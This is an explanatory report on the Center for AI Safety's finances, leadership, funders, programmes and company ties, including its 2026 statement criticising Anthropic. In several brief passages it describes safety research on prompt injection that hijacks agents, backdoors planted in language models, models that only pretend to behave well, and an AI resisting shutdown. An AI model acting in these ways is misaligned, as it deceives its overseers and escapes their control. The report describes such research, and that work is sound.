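The 2024 return lists ten people, including both staff and directors, with eight paid and two unpaid, according to Lucidodata. Tallinn is probably one of the unpaid two, because a wealthy donor has little reason to take a fee. The other could be an outside director or a non-voting officer. CAIS therefore seems to have had one director independent of both staff and known donors in 2022, and probably no more than one in 2024. The official count on the return may be higher, since Tallinn would qualify as independent there.

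### Staff numbers

CAIS had five employees in 2022, including Hendrycks. That figure, from Form 990, counts everyone who was on the payroll at any time in the calendar year, however briefly. The other four earned a total of $237,128, or about $59,000 each on average. The average is low partly because CAIS existed for only nine months of the year.

The job site Built In listed 25 employees in June 2026. Such company profiles give a rough headcount at one time and may be out of date. The tax form also counts people who left during the year, so its method would give the same number or a higher one. If both figures are accurate, the staff grew at least fivefold in about three and a half years.

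The returns for 2023 and 2024 also contain employee counts, which would show when the growth happened. CAIS's expenses rose tenfold in 2023, which suggests that much of the growth came that year, but some of the increase paid for computing and programmes.

By January 2024, Cause IQ listed Bri Treece as chief operating officer of CAIS. Treece was also secretary of the Action Fund. Josué Estrada, who had held the same post at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a large philanthropic organization, became chief operating officer of CAIS in 2025. Besides running operations, Estrada was asked to build long-term relationships with donors, which CAIS needed because it had lost its largest known funder.

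In spring 2026, CAIS was recruiting for communications and management jobs on Built In, including a narrative strategist to manage its public messages and a communications lead to explain technical research to general readers. In May, Built In also listed openings for a newsletter editor, an operations manager and a chief of staff to the president. CAIS had not yet announced that it would have a president of this kind.

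### Pay

Lucidodata gives these totals for 2024, by post and without names:

| Post | Pay in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Executive director | $321,000 |
| Policy lead | $213,000 |
| Research engineer | $192,000 |
| Director | $168,000 |
| Project manager | $164,000 |
| Research engineer | $153,000 |
| Research engineer | $144,000 |

Apart from officers, directors and certain senior managers, a charity has to list only its five highest-paid employees who earned more than $100,000. The policy lead, the project manager and the three research engineers make five, so other employees may also have earned more than $100,000. The list is better evidence of which skills CAIS paid most for than of how large each team was. Research engineers write the code and run the experiments behind technical papers, and AI companies compete to hire them. The "director" may be a paid board member or an employee with that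 job title.

The seven people in the table received about $1.36 million, or 19 percent of CAIS's spending in 2024. The highest reported pay rose by 45 percent from 2023, when it was $221,000, while total spending fell by 12 percent. Hendrycks was the executive director in 2024. His annual pay had about doubled since 2022, when he received $119,465 for about nine months, equivalent to roughly $159,000 a year.

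Another published figure for Hendrycks's 2024 compensation is $314,000. The difference is most likely benefits, since Form 990 lists taxable pay separately from items such as health insurance and retirement contributions, and Lucidodata's breakdown includes benefits. Comparisons with other directors' compensation should use the same columns for each person.

Tax law bars a charity from paying its insiders more than a reasonable amount for their work. CAIS's pay is legally presumed reasonable if directors with no personal interest in it approve it in advance, compare it with pay for similar jobs and record their reasons. On the 2022 board, only two outside directors, Zhang and Kvist, could have reviewed Hendrycks's salary. His salary is not extraordinary. The Action Fund, which spent about a third as much as the charity, paid Krovi nearly as much in the same year, and an AI company would probably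 offer Hendrycks much more.

### Nick Beckstead's path from funder to grantee

The policy lead in 2024 was probably Nick Beckstead, who had previously worked for both of CAIS's first large funders. Beckstead (2025), in *About Me*, describes the sequence of jobs, and the EA Forum's *Nick Beckstead* adds some of the dates:

- In 2014 Beckstead joined Open Philanthropy, where he became a programme officer. His grants covered several fields, including machine learning for AI safety.
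- In November 2021 he became chief executive of the FTX Foundation and ran its Future Fund, which later paid for CAIS's first summer course.
- In November 2022 he resigned with the rest of the Future Fund team as FTX collapsed. He then worked as a consultant on AI safety and governance.
- He became policy lead at CAIS at some point after that, and had left by February 2025.

The dates give little reason to suspect that Beckstead, as a grantmaker, favoured a future employer. He had left Open Philanthropy a year before its first grant to CAIS, and he presumably did not plan for the Future Fund to fail. He also did not bring a funder's budget to CAIS. His career is better evidence of how small the field was. People who had assessed grants knew the organizations that received them, and many held similar views about which AI risks mattered. This familiarity could influence funding and hiring without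 anyone making a deal.

After CAIS, Beckstead founded the Secure AI Project, a 501(c)(4) in San Francisco. Siviq's *Secure AI Project* shows that the group received $195,025 in 2024 and spent nothing, so its work had barely begun by year's end. It advocates laws, similar in approach to California's SB 53, that would require large AI developers to publish safety protocols and would protect whistleblowers.

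### New leaders in June 2026

On 2 June 2026 CAIS announced that Devin Kim would become its president. Kim had been an early employee at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, where he led work on research infrastructure and on tools for post-training its Grok models. Post-training is the stage that shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from a large body of text. Before that he was an engineer at Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers. His work there included trust and safety systems. Fortune (2024) reported that Hendrycks was an adviser to both companies.

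The Center for AI Safety called the presidency a newly created role, although Hendrycks had used the title in its first tax return. Kim leads the research mission and organizational strategy, strengthens field-building, and represents CAIS to policymakers, national security officials and AI researchers. Hendrycks remains executive director, but Cause IQ had earlier listed him as research director too, so Kim seems to have taken over part of his job. CAIS did not say how the two would divide decisions, who would have the final say, or whether Kim would have a board seat.

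Two more senior appointments followed in the same month. Rochelle Nadhiri became head of public engagement on 8 June. She had previously been a head of communications at the trading app Robinhood and had managed a $50 million research fund at Meta. The Center for AI Safety (2026) put her in charge of media relations and of explaining its research to people outside the technical community.

Phil Lau, a former head of operations for a research group at Google, became vice-president of operations. The Center for AI Safety (2026) announced on 29 June that he would oversee the operations and programme teams. Kim and Lau now hold much of the responsibility for strategy and operations that Estrada received in 2025. CAIS did not mention Estrada in the announcement, and it is unclear whether he was still chief operating officer.

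These appointments brought in people with experience managing large organizations and reaching the public. Only Kim, of the three, has a background in building AI systems. CAIS still had prominent researchers. Mantas Mazeika, a research scientist there, joined the European Commission's scientific panel on the AI Act at about the same time, according to the *CAIS Newsroom*. The newsroom lists no leadership appointment after Lau's, although it includes later news, such as the statement about Anthropic.

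### The Frontier Security Institute

CAIS announced the Frontier Security Institute (FSI) on the same day as Kim's appointment. The institute works in Washington and aims to help the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, Congress and allied governments understand, buy and use advanced AI. CAIS calls it a "translation layer" between these institutions and AI developers.

The center's executive director, Isaac "Ike" Harris, spent 23 years as a US Navy officer and commanded the destroyer USS Ramage. He later advised the secretary of defense on China and technology security, worked for the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and was a vice-president at Exiger, a supply chain risk company. He is an adjunct senior fellow at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, according to the FDD page *Isaac A. Harris*.

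Jeremy Pelter, the chief operating officer, was previously acting secretary of commerce and deputy under secretary for industry and security, a post in the part of the Commerce Department that handles export controls. Aaron Frank, a computational social scientist formerly at the research organization RAND, directs research. Susan Malandrino, a former adviser at the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies, runs communications.

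In a podcast interview on Zeno.FM, Harris discussed why the government cannot simply "buy AI". Developers often improve their models against tests of software engineering, which reveal little about how a model would perform in a war. A commander also cannot run the same war several times to see how often the model fails. The institute planned four programmes before its launch, which the Frontier Security Institute's *Research* and the Frontier Security Institute's *Frontier AI* describe:

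- "Lab Distillation" combines findings from AI companies that cannot legally share them with one another. The institute removes the companies' names and summarizes the results for federal officials.
- The testing programme develops a way to evaluate advanced models that fits how the Pentagon tests and buys technology. Scale AI is the partner.
- Research on strategic deterrence examines how advanced AI affects the balance between nuclear powers.
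- A week-long certificate course teaches federal policymakers about AI policy. George Mason University is the partner.

The first programme depends on companies trusting the institute to protect their secrets, and on officials trusting that it has not softened the findings to please the companies. Removing names also makes the summaries harder for outsiders to check.

By July 2026 the Frontier Security Institute had appointed 14 fellows to advise on its studies, war games and briefings. They include two former CIA analysts, a designer of professional war games and a former official who worked on chip export controls. Most have backgrounds in defence, intelligence or security policy, and the institute describes none of them as an AI safety researcher. Fellows typically have their main jobs elsewhere, possibly at AI companies or defence contractors, so some may have an interest in the policies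 they write about. The institute plans an editorial review of everything they publish under its name.

### Whether the institute is a separate legal body

The Frontier Security Institute has described its status in different ways. In a May 2026 draft of its website, it called itself "independently governed", but its *For AI Researchers* also referred to CAIS as its parent. In July it described itself as an independent organization "at the Center for AI Safety".

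The institute's existence as a separate legal entity is unconfirmed. An affiliate can be a separate corporation with its own board, a corporation whose board CAIS appoints, or a programme inside CAIS with its own name and staff. The draft site listed four senior staff, Harris, Pelter, Frank and Malandrino, under the heading "Our directors" and named no separate board. There does not appear to be a public tax exemption in the institute's name, though a body founded in 2026 might still be waiting for one.

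If the institute is a programme of CAIS, CAIS's directors have legal authority over it, and any lobbying by its staff counts towards CAIS's lobbying limit. A separate charity would have its own directors and its own limit. The institute describes its work as "Translation, not lobbying", which is plausible for research and briefings that take no position on a bill.

The Frontier Security Institute says CAIS funds it, but neither has published an amount. The institute's *Frequently asked questions* lists philanthropies concerned with AI risk and American strategic advantage among its audiences, so the institute may also seek money elsewhere. It says it has independent leadership and editorial standards, and CAIS may well respect them. But as long as CAIS is its main funder, CAIS can shrink or close the institute by cutting its budget, whatever the legal arrangement. If the two are separate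 bodies, CAIS's return for 2026 should show whether it treats the institute as a related organization and how much it gave to it.

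## How funding shaped the programmes

CAIS's donors can shrink a programme by declining to pay for it, which is much the same power that CAIS has over the institute. Grant agreements are private, so it is hard to know how far donors have used that power. If they have influenced CAIS, there should be signs of it, such as a programme that exists only because someone earmarked money for it, a programme that stopped when that money ran out, or a change of direction soon after one large funder replaced another.

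Apparent signs of a funder's influence can mislead, because an organization may end a programme that has served its purpose, and a funder may start giving because it likes a change the organization has already made. The order of events matters, as does whether CAIS could have paid for the work with other money.

CAIS never ran ML Safety Scholars, its 2022 summer course, in full again after the course's funder, FTX's Future Fund, collapsed. The loss of funding seems to be one reason, and the high dropout rate gave CAIS another.

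### The Philosophy Fellowship

*Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety* (Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks, 2022) invited doctoral students and recent PhDs to work on conceptual problems from January to August 2023. It offered each fellow $60,000, plus student fees and a housing stipend. CAIS took a dozen philosophers, so the basic payments came to about $720,000.

Open Philanthropy's earmarked grant is dated February 2023, a month after the fellowship was due to start, so CAIS had offered the stipends before the grant was formally in place. CAIS may have had an informal promise, or it may have been ready to use cash it already held, in which case the fellowship did not depend on the earmarked grant.

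The fellows had written 21 papers by December 2023, according to the Center for AI Safety's review of that year, and CAIS now puts the total at more than 25. *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* lists many of them. Elliott Thornley worked on the shutdown problem, which is how to design a capable AI system that does not resist being switched off. J. Dmitri Gallow examined "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek power. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini argued that agents built on language models reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe. A funder worried about extinction is unlikely to have asked for that conclusion, so the fellows seem to have had real freedom.

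They also started three workshops and two books, and Kirk-Giannini and Hendrycks edited a special issue of *Philosophical Studies* that received more than 30 papers. These numbers are some evidence that the fellowship drew philosophers to a subject few of them had worked on. They do not show how much it added, because academic philosophers would have published something that year anyway.

Zhang wrote in a comment under the announcement that a second round would depend partly on the results of the first, but that CAIS would be "excited to run this again next year" if all went well. CAIS reported that the first round did go well, but no second round followed, and Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Field Building* lists the fellowship as a past project. To start again in January, CAIS would have had to decide in the autumn of 2023, just as Open Philanthropy was withdrawing as a funder.

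The timing is consistent with the fellowship ending because its funding ran out. But CAIS could probably have paid the roughly $1 million for another round from its reserves, unless donors had restricted how that money could be used. CAIS seems to have been willing to run the fellowship with a donor's help but not to pay for it alone.

The Center for AI Safety revived the idea in the summer of 2026 with the AI and Society Fellowship, a three-month programme for scholars of economics, law, international relations and related fields. It said the programme built on the success of the philosophers' fellowship, but did not name a funder.

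### SafeBench and Schmidt Sciences

SafeBench was a competition for new benchmarks in AI safety. CAIS opened it on 25 March 2024, five months after the exit grant, with $250,000 in prizes. The money came from Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Wendy Schmidt and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google.

The competition drew nearly 100 submissions, and CAIS named eight winners in April 2025, according to Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. Three received $50,000 each:

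- Cybench sets AI models 40 professional-level hacking exercises.
- AgentDojo tests whether instructions hidden in untrusted data can hijack an AI agent.
- BackdoorLLM covers attacks that plant hidden flaws in language models, much like the trojans of CAIS's 2022 competition.

Five others received $20,000 each. One of them, Poser, contains 324 pairs of models. In each pair, one model consistently behaves well and the other only pretends to. Researchers have to tell them apart by examining their internal workings.

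Schmidt Sciences' money probably made a competition of SafeBench's size possible, but CAIS seems to have set the terms. SafeBench's four categories were robustness, monitoring, alignment and safety applications. The first three are also problems in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which Hendrycks and his co-authors had published two and a half years earlier, and the fourth is close to what that paper calls systemic safety. The rules in *$250k in prizes* also required benchmarks to distinguish clearly between safety and capabilities, as the founders had long wanted.

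Some of the prize money also rewarded projects that would have existed anyway, because researchers could enter any benchmark they had released after the launch date. There appears to have been no second round.

CAIS ran competitions with prize money from the Future Fund and Open Philanthropy. Scale AI later sponsored a contest for question writers, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Competition Terms*. CAIS kept running competitions as its funders changed, which suggests that it had the idea first and then looked for someone to finance it.

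### The compute cluster

The compute cluster was CAIS's most expensive known programme in 2023. It opened that February with 256 A100 processors and a support team. According to Impala's copy of CAIS's tax return for the year, the cluster cost $2.8 million, or 34 percent of all spending.

The return does not list who paid for the cluster. Open Philanthropy was CAIS's main funder that year, so its general support very probably covered a large part of the cost. The cluster opened three months after the first Open Philanthropy grant, and CAIS might not have started on this scale without that grant, though Open Philanthropy is not known to have asked for a cluster.

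By November 2023, about 200 people were using the cluster for 63 projects and had produced 32 papers. By the end of 2024, it had supported around 350 researchers and 109 papers, which had more than 4,000 citations, according to the Center for AI Safety's review of that year. More than two-thirds of the papers came out in 2024, after Open Philanthropy's exit, although some must have come from work begun in 2023. If the cluster cost another $2.8 million in 2024, the average over both years was about $51,000 a paper.

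CAIS surveyed the cluster's users in 2023. Of the labs that responded, 70 percent said their project would not have been possible in its current scope without the cluster. The other 30 percent said the cluster had sped up their research significantly.

This is weak evidence of the cluster's value. CAIS did not say how many labs responded, and labs that had gained little may not have replied. Those that did were receiving free computing, so they had a reason to praise it. A project that was impossible "in its current scope" might also have gone ahead on a smaller scale. In its tax return, CAIS attributes the 70 percent to "researchers" without mentioning that only some labs had answered. A better test would be to count how many of the applicants CAIS turned away did the work elsewhere.

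Neither the donors nor CAIS seems to have controlled the research closely. CAIS pointed applicants to *Unsolved Problems* and its own course for suitable topics, but said it would consider others. Researchers used the cluster to detect malware on Android phones and to catch language models lying by asking them unrelated follow-up questions. One group discovered the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" fails to infer that B is A.

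A funder influenced who could use the cluster. An older version of the cluster's web page limited new outside applications to researchers with AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences. CAIS had previously given priority to professors, according to its *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*. The older page mentions an award from NeurIPS 2023, held that December, so its text dates from after Open Philanthropy's exit. CAIS did not say that Schmidt Sciences was paying for the computing, but it would otherwise have had little reason to favour one philanthropy's grantees. This is the most direct sign of a funder's influence on any CAIS programme, and it concerns the choice of people more than topics.

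The cluster has since shrunk by 69 percent, to 80 processors. If costs fell in proportion, it would now cost about $875,000 a year. CAIS does not appear to have explained the change. It may have wanted to save money, but demand may also have fallen, since the A100 dates from 2020 and many researchers now need newer processors.

### What grew and what stopped

Public databases do not appear to break down CAIS's 2024 spending by programme as they do for 2023. The best substitutes are CAIS's yearly reviews, which it wrote partly to attract donations. They describe successes in detail and do not report closures.

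| Programme | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cluster | 256 processors, 32 papers by November | 77 new papers | 80 processors by late 2026 |
| Fellowships | A dozen philosophers | None in the yearly review | Scholars in economics, law and other fields, 2026 |
| Online courses | About 100 participants | 240 participants | More than 1,000, by CAIS's count |
| Competitions | Trojan detection, 125 teams | SafeBench opened | SafeBench winners, 2025 |
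| Newsletter subscribers | More than 7,500, across two newsletters | More than 24,000, for one | No comparable figure |
| Action Fund spending | $139,139 | $2,394,762 | No full-year figure |

The course figures are only roughly comparable. CAIS reported in its 2023 tax return that it trained 291 students through its technical course, nearly three times the number it gave in its review of the same year. The 2024 figure is for a different course, which is based on the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* and does not require a technical background.

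Open Philanthropy's earmarked grant of $1,433,000 was larger than the $1.2 million CAIS recorded in 2023 for all field-building other than the cluster. The grant looks more important in this comparison than as a share of Open Philanthropy's giving. Some of it paid for prizes from 2022, so the two amounts don't cover exactly the same work. Even so, projects chosen by Open Philanthropy may have made up most of CAIS's field-building outside the cluster in 2023.

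CAIS spent about $971,000 less in 2024 than in 2023. The end of the fellowship, with its $720,000 in basic payments, could explain most of the fall. The Action Fund's spending rose by about $2.3 million over the same period. Despite the loss of Open Philanthropy as a funder, the two organizations' combined spending grew by 16 percent, and their work shifted towards lobbying.

Hendrycks and his colleagues formed the Action Fund three months before the exit, so the exit cannot have caused the decision to lobby. Later donors, above all Jaan Tallinn, enabled the Action Fund to grow so quickly.

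CAIS kept fairly closely to its research plans after the exit. In December 2023 it said its projects for the next year would address catastrophic biological risks, international coordination, and the technical basis for standards and regulation. In 2024 it released WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that test AI models for knowledge useful in biological, chemical and cyber attacks. It also published HarmBench, a standard way to test whether attacks can make a model misbehave. The US and UK AI safety institutes used HarmBench on one of Anthropic's models. International coordination hardly appears in the 2024 review.

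Some of this research received earmarked funding. Grantable lists the purpose of Manifold for Charity's 2024 grant as "Removing Hazardous Knowledge from AIs", which closely matches the work around WMDP. CAIS had announced its interest in biological risks before 2024, so the grant more likely supported an existing plan than created a new one.

### The work of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 Hendrycks published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats very powerful AI as a problem of deterrence between states, somewhat like nuclear weapons. That spring CAIS also introduced AI Frontiers, a platform for commentary by outside experts. In October 2025 CAIS released the Remote Labor Index, which measures how well AI agents complete paid freelance projects in 23 job categories.

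The AI Dashboard followed in November 2025. It ranks leading models on text tasks, vision tasks and risk. The risk score averages six tests for dangers such as help with dual-use biology, overconfidence and lying under pressure, and a lower score means a safer model. The Center for AI Safety runs the tests itself so that readers can compare companies' models on equal terms.

In 2026 CAIS's researchers published work on AI wellbeing, which tries to measure states in AI models that function like pleasure and pain. They also worked on reducing political manipulation by models, on deterrence, and on cheating by AI agents. The Frontier Security Institute extended CAIS's interest in national security. CAIS was doing more work on governments, jobs and public information than in 2023.

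Most of this came too long after Open Philanthropy's exit for the exit to be an obvious cause. *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared 17 months after the exit grant, and the AI Dashboard about two years after it. Several projects also had earlier origins. The dashboard's risk score uses MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 CAIS benchmark that measures deception and power-seeking in text-based games. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini published "A Case for AI Wellbeing" in July 2023, while they were CAIS fellows, nearly three years before CAIS's own paper on the subject.

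AI had also changed. Agents could do hardly any freelance work in 2023, so there was little reason to test them on it. The topics of CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter* similarly changed with events. In autumn 2026 it covered the midterm elections, cyberattacks and an agreement between AI companies and the White House, but it had already reported on a White House meeting with AI labs in May 2023.

### The argument that funders led

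Journalists were already asking in 2023 whether Open Philanthropy's money was steering AI policy towards extreme risks. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) reported for Politico that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that these advisers would get policymakers to focus on an AI apocalypse at the expense of other concerns, and that leading AI companies would benefit. Fortune (2023) repeated the concern a few days later. In *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, Matsakis (2023) found that several well-funded new groups had appeared in the city within months, most with links to effective altruism.

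A Washington Post story carried by Anchorage Daily News, *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), had described a similar effort at universities that July. It reported that Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on developing people to work on the dangers of AI. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* said Open Philanthropy had also provided "majority support" to CAIS, which fits the higher estimate of the funder's share of CAIS's income.

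CAIS's public language also changed while Open Philanthropy was its main funder. Its *About Us* page from the time of its early projects described its mission as promoting "reliability and safety" through technical research and advocacy among researchers. By the summer of 2023, it was known around the world for a statement about extinction. That July, it also posted cost-effectiveness estimates for student programmes on the Effective Altruism Forum, where donors in the movement were likely to see them.

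CAIS's emphasis can seem to have followed its donors: extinction when Open Philanthropy was paying, then legislation with Tallinn's money and security when it worked with Eric Schmidt. Schmidt had chaired a US government commission on AI and national security. His philanthropy paid for SafeBench, the philanthropy's grantees received special access to the cluster, and he co-wrote the paper that marked CAIS's turn towards security. Tallinn joined CAIS's board and was probably the largest donor to its lobbying arm. Both men also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, a CAIS paper from October 2025 with 31 authors.

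### The argument that CAIS led

CAIS's language changed because it became more open about a worry Hendrycks already had. The same early page credits him with a framework for analysing how AI research papers contribute to existential risk, a subject he had deliberately played down in *Unsolved Problems*.

Most of Open Philanthropy's money was general support. Its one earmarked grant and three 2024 grants for particular work, from OpenAI's foundation, Georgetown and Manifold for Charity, total about $2.3 million, or 7 percent of CAIS's revenue from 2022 to 2024. The true share of earmarked money could be higher, because unnamed donors may also have attached conditions. Dependence on Open Philanthropy did not keep CAIS from publishing the extinction statement.

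CAIS kept pursuing its 2021 agenda after the exit of the funder that had supposedly set its direction. In 2024 its researchers published a paper on "safetywashing" that compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities. Most of the safety scores rose with general capabilities, so a developer could appear to make progress on safety merely by building a stronger model. The paper made the founders' rule against capabilities research measurable.

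The case that Schmidt had no influence is less complete. The SafeBench prizes equalled only 3.5 percent of CAIS's spending in 2024, far too little to change its direction. Donald Trump's election also made national security a more useful subject in Washington, regardless of who funded CAIS. But how much Schmidt Sciences spent on the cluster, if anything, is not public. Co-writing a paper also gives a person more influence over its contents than most donors have.

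Donors seem to have affected the size of CAIS's programmes much more than its ideas. The summer course and the Philosophy Fellowship, which paid outsiders for months of work, both stopped after their funders left. The cluster, which gave outsiders access to expensive machines, shrank. Research by CAIS's own staff, the textbook and the online courses continued throughout.

### Funders who choose groups that already agree

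Donors can shape a field without changing what any organization works on. Suppose five groups work on extreme risks and five on present-day harms, each with $1 million a year. If a funder gives each extreme-risk group another $4 million, the share of money going to extreme risks rises from half to 83 percent. The critics of 2023 could therefore be right about the field even if no funder ever told CAIS what to study.

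Open Philanthropy shaped CAIS more by supporting its founders early on than by controlling it directly. Before its first grant to CAIS, it had supported Hendrycks as a doctoral student. It had also awarded more than $1.5 million to two Stanford academics to launch the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, where Zhang organized programmes before co-founding CAIS. Open Philanthropy was public about its reasons. In a reply to the Post story, under *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, one of its employees wrote that AI and other emerging technologies could threaten billions of lives.

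Open Philanthropy's exit offers a partial test of its influence. If its funding had kept CAIS working on subjects CAIS did not care about, CAIS should have dropped them once the money stopped. CAIS gave up the philosophers for a time but kept working on attacks against models, deception and dangerous knowledge. However, Tallinn worried about many of the same risks, so this does not show what CAIS would have done with donors who did not. Its original grant proposals would be better evidence, because they would show whether it changed its plans to win Open Philanthropy's support, but neither organization has published them.

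## Ties to AI companies and the question of independence

A company can influence a nonprofit without funding it, for instance by taking on its director as an adviser or its staff as research partners. Hendrycks has advised at least three AI companies while running CAIS, and he co-founded one of them, the security startup Gray Swan.

| Company | Business | Hendrycks's role | Pay and shares |
|---|---|---|---|
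| xAI | Builds the Grok models | Safety adviser from July 2023 | $1 a year, no shares |
| Scale AI | Supplies data and testing to AI developers | Adviser from November 2024 | $12 a year, no shares |
| Gray Swan | Sells security tools for AI models | Co-founder, then unpaid adviser from July 2024 | Shares until July 2024, then none |

Hendrycks apparently gave up his advisory work on 18 November 2026. He spoke that day at the New York Times's DealBook Summit, where the moderator said Hendrycks had been a safety adviser to several AI companies until hours earlier (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). On the same day, CAIS published a statement attacking Anthropic, which develops Claude and competes with xAI. The timing suggests that Hendrycks did not want to criticize Anthropic while advising its competitors. But by then he had led CAIS while advising xAI for more than three years.

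### The posts at xAI and Scale AI

*Dan Hendrycks appointed to advise Musk's xAI* (Peters and Roth, 2023) reported the first appointment, Hendrycks's advisory role at xAI, in July 2023, the month he and his colleagues formed the Action Fund. Hendrycks told *Time* that year that he expected xAI to become a leading developer anyway because of Elon Musk's resources, and that he would rather help make its systems safe. He said he took $1 a year and no shares to avoid conflicts of interest.

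His terms at Scale AI were similar. Hendrycks joked in a statement that the post paid 12 times as much as the one at xAI (Goldman, 2024, *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*). He also said he and Scale had already worked together for a year on research and model testing. Goldman thought Scale would gain from Hendrycks's connections across the industry, and perhaps from his closeness to Musk, who had just helped Donald Trump win the presidency.

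Hendrycks also says he turned down $20 million in xAI shares, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog by Scott Alexander, who is sympathetic to AI safety campaigners. If the figure is right, he gave up about 60 times his 2024 salary from CAIS.

The nominal pay removes the most obvious reason to favour these companies, but an adviser may still hold back criticism to keep access to their plans and some say in their decisions. CAIS also rates AI models on its AI Dashboard, and for about a year it did so while its director advised a developer. Outsiders can repeat published tests such as MACHIAVELLI, which limits how far CAIS could favour any developer, but CAIS chose which tests to include.

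Some evidence suggests that Hendrycks influenced xAI. Musk endorsed SB 1047, the California safety bill that the Action Fund sponsored, and Alexander guessed that Hendrycks deserved much of the credit. xAI supported the bill, while OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it. The bill would have applied to xAI's own largest models, so the company was accepting a burden. But it may have found the requirements easy to meet, and Musk had worried about AI long before he met Hendrycks.

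### Humanity's Last Exam

CAIS's best-known project with a company is Humanity's Last Exam, a test it built with Scale AI. They asked for questions in September 2024 and released the exam in January 2025. They wanted questions at the limit of expert knowledge because leading models did so well on older tests, such as Hendrycks's MMLU, that their scores no longer showed which was better. Contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes. The organizers tried each question on several leading models and kept those the models got wrong, which experts then reviewed. The finished exam has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects. The best models at the time of release answered fewer than 10 percent correctly.

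Scale's money and staff made a larger exam possible, and Scale gained publicity as an evaluator of AI. The exam fits less well with the founders' rule against raising general capabilities because, like MMLU, it gives developers a score to aim for. CAIS can fairly reply that governments and the public need to know how capable models are becoming, although the same argument would justify much ordinary benchmark work.

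xAI featured its score on the exam when it launched Grok 4 in July 2025, while Hendrycks was advising the company. Nobody has shown that xAI had an unfair advantage. Even so, an organization that sets an exam would normally avoid advising one of the candidates.

CAIS and Scale later produced the Remote Labor Index together, and Scale is also a partner of the Frontier Security Institute. Scale doesn't compete directly with Anthropic, but Meta does, and Meta bought almost half of Scale in June 2025.

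### Gray Swan and SB 1047

The most serious accusation about Hendrycks's business interests came during the fight over SB 1047. Gorrell (2024), in *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill*, pointed out that Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, which had just launched publicly with tools for checking the safety of AI models. The article appeared in Pirate Wires on 19 July 2024, about five months into the Action Fund's campaign for the bill. Gorrell argued that Gray Swan seemed well placed to supply the data that the bill's audits would need, so if the bill passed, developers would buy more testing from Gray Swan and Hendrycks's shares would rise in value.

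Gorrell also quoted the Action Fund's senior policy counsel as saying that CAIS set up the fund "partially" because Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, had contacted CAIS, which wanted a body that could do more direct policy work. This is the closest thing to a public explanation of the fund's founding. It also means that Hendrycks and his colleagues were in touch with Wiener at least six months before he introduced SB 1047.

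Gray Swan (2024) replied on 25 July that it took no position on the bill, was not and would not become a compliance auditor, and would not design its products to meet the bill's auditing requirements. It also announced that Hendrycks would give up his whole stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. It is unclear whether he sold the shares or gave them away. Alexander first wrote that Hendrycks had given away about $20 million in shares, then corrected this in a footnote, saying that the Gray Swan stake was worth far less and that the $20 million figure referred to the xAI offer.

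Gray Swan answered only part of the accusation. Gorrell had written about tools that produce data for an audit, and a company can sell those without being an auditor. Customers could also have used Gray Swan's products for compliance even if nobody had designed them for it. But the few companies whose models SB 1047 covered are rich enough to develop their own tests, so the bill might have brought Gray Swan little direct business. Gray Swan could have gained more if the law had made safety testing normal across the industry.

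Hendrycks probably didn't support the bill for profit. He had published on these dangers since 2021 and had campaigned on them before Gray Swan launched, and he gave up the shares within a week of the article. But he still had a conflict of interest, whether or not it influenced him, and he dealt with it only after a journalist wrote about it.

The Action Fund was also badly placed to handle the conflict internally. Directors without a stake in the matter usually decide whether an officer's outside business is acceptable. If Hendrycks and Krovi were the Action Fund's only directors, only Krovi could have reviewed the conflict, and Krovi worked for an organization whose president was Hendrycks.

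### The MisAnthropic Statement

By 2026, Hendrycks had moved from supporting narrow technical rules to what he called "a more blunt intervention". On the DealBook panel, he argued for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs because the companies had blocked the narrower rules for years. He would exempt specialized models such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, and let companies keep selling access to their existing models. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, objected that enforcing a pause would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". Constantin reported that Hendrycks also accused Anthropic of having no safety plan.

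The accusation against Anthropic was the theme of *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which CAIS had released that day. Its signers say Anthropic is racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. They also say the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, has weakened its safety pledges, and has lobbied for rules that suit it. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

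Anthropic went public the next day. It raised more than $81 billion at a $1.5 trillion valuation, the largest public offering ever, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks. CAIS had chosen the moment when criticism would get the most attention from investors, but there is no obvious sign that the criticism reduced demand for the shares.

The signers disagree about most questions concerning AI. They include the leaders of several groups that want to halt or slow AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed it up. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart, the psychologist Steven Pinker and three mathematicians who won the Fields Medal also signed. Some signers work for companies with commercial interests in AI. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

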